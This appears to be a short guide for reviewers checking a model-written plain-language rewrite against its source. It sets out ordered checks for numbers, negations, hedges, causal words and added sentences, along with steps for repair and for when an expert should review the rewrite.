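Before reading the rewrite, list the claims in the source that readers must not lose. Then go through both texts in this order:

| Check first | What to look for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Numbers | Amounts, units, dates, doses | Is the number in the source, and does it refer to the same thing? |
| 2. Negations | "not", "no", "without", "unless", "except" | Has one disappeared, or does a broader term now follow it? |
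| 3. Hedges | "may", "probably", "some", "in this trial" | Is the rewrite more certain or more general than the source? |
| 4. Causal words | "because", "so", "helps", "prevents", "leads to" | Does the source state this connection? |
| 5. Added sentences | Sentences with no match in the source, especially near the end | Is this a checked explanation or a new claim? |

Nobody has tested this exact order. The first four checks come first because they are quick and because one wrong word can reverse a piece of advice. Most of them can begin with a word search of both the source and the rewrite, since searching only the rewrite would miss a "not" that the model dropped.

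Next, the reviewer should tick off the essential claims one by one. The reviewer should repair each confirmed error separately, reread the sentences around it, and measure the reading level and length again. If a model made the repair, the reviewer should repeat the five checks on everything the model changed.

A reviewer should loosen the target reading level or length if an essential claim doesn't fit, or if a second attempt at repair brings back an old error or causes a new one. If only one target is fixed, the reviewer should relax the other. If both are fixed, the reviewer should remove a less important point entirely or split the text into two documents.

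An expert should read any rewrite that people will use to make decisions about medical treatment, legal rights, money or safety. An expert should also read a rewrite if it contains explanations that nobody has checked, or if the person checking it doesn't fully understand the source. When less is at stake, an expert can read a sample, and then the whole batch if the sample contains a harmful error.

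Experts need the source next to the rewrite to check for missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewed text without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.
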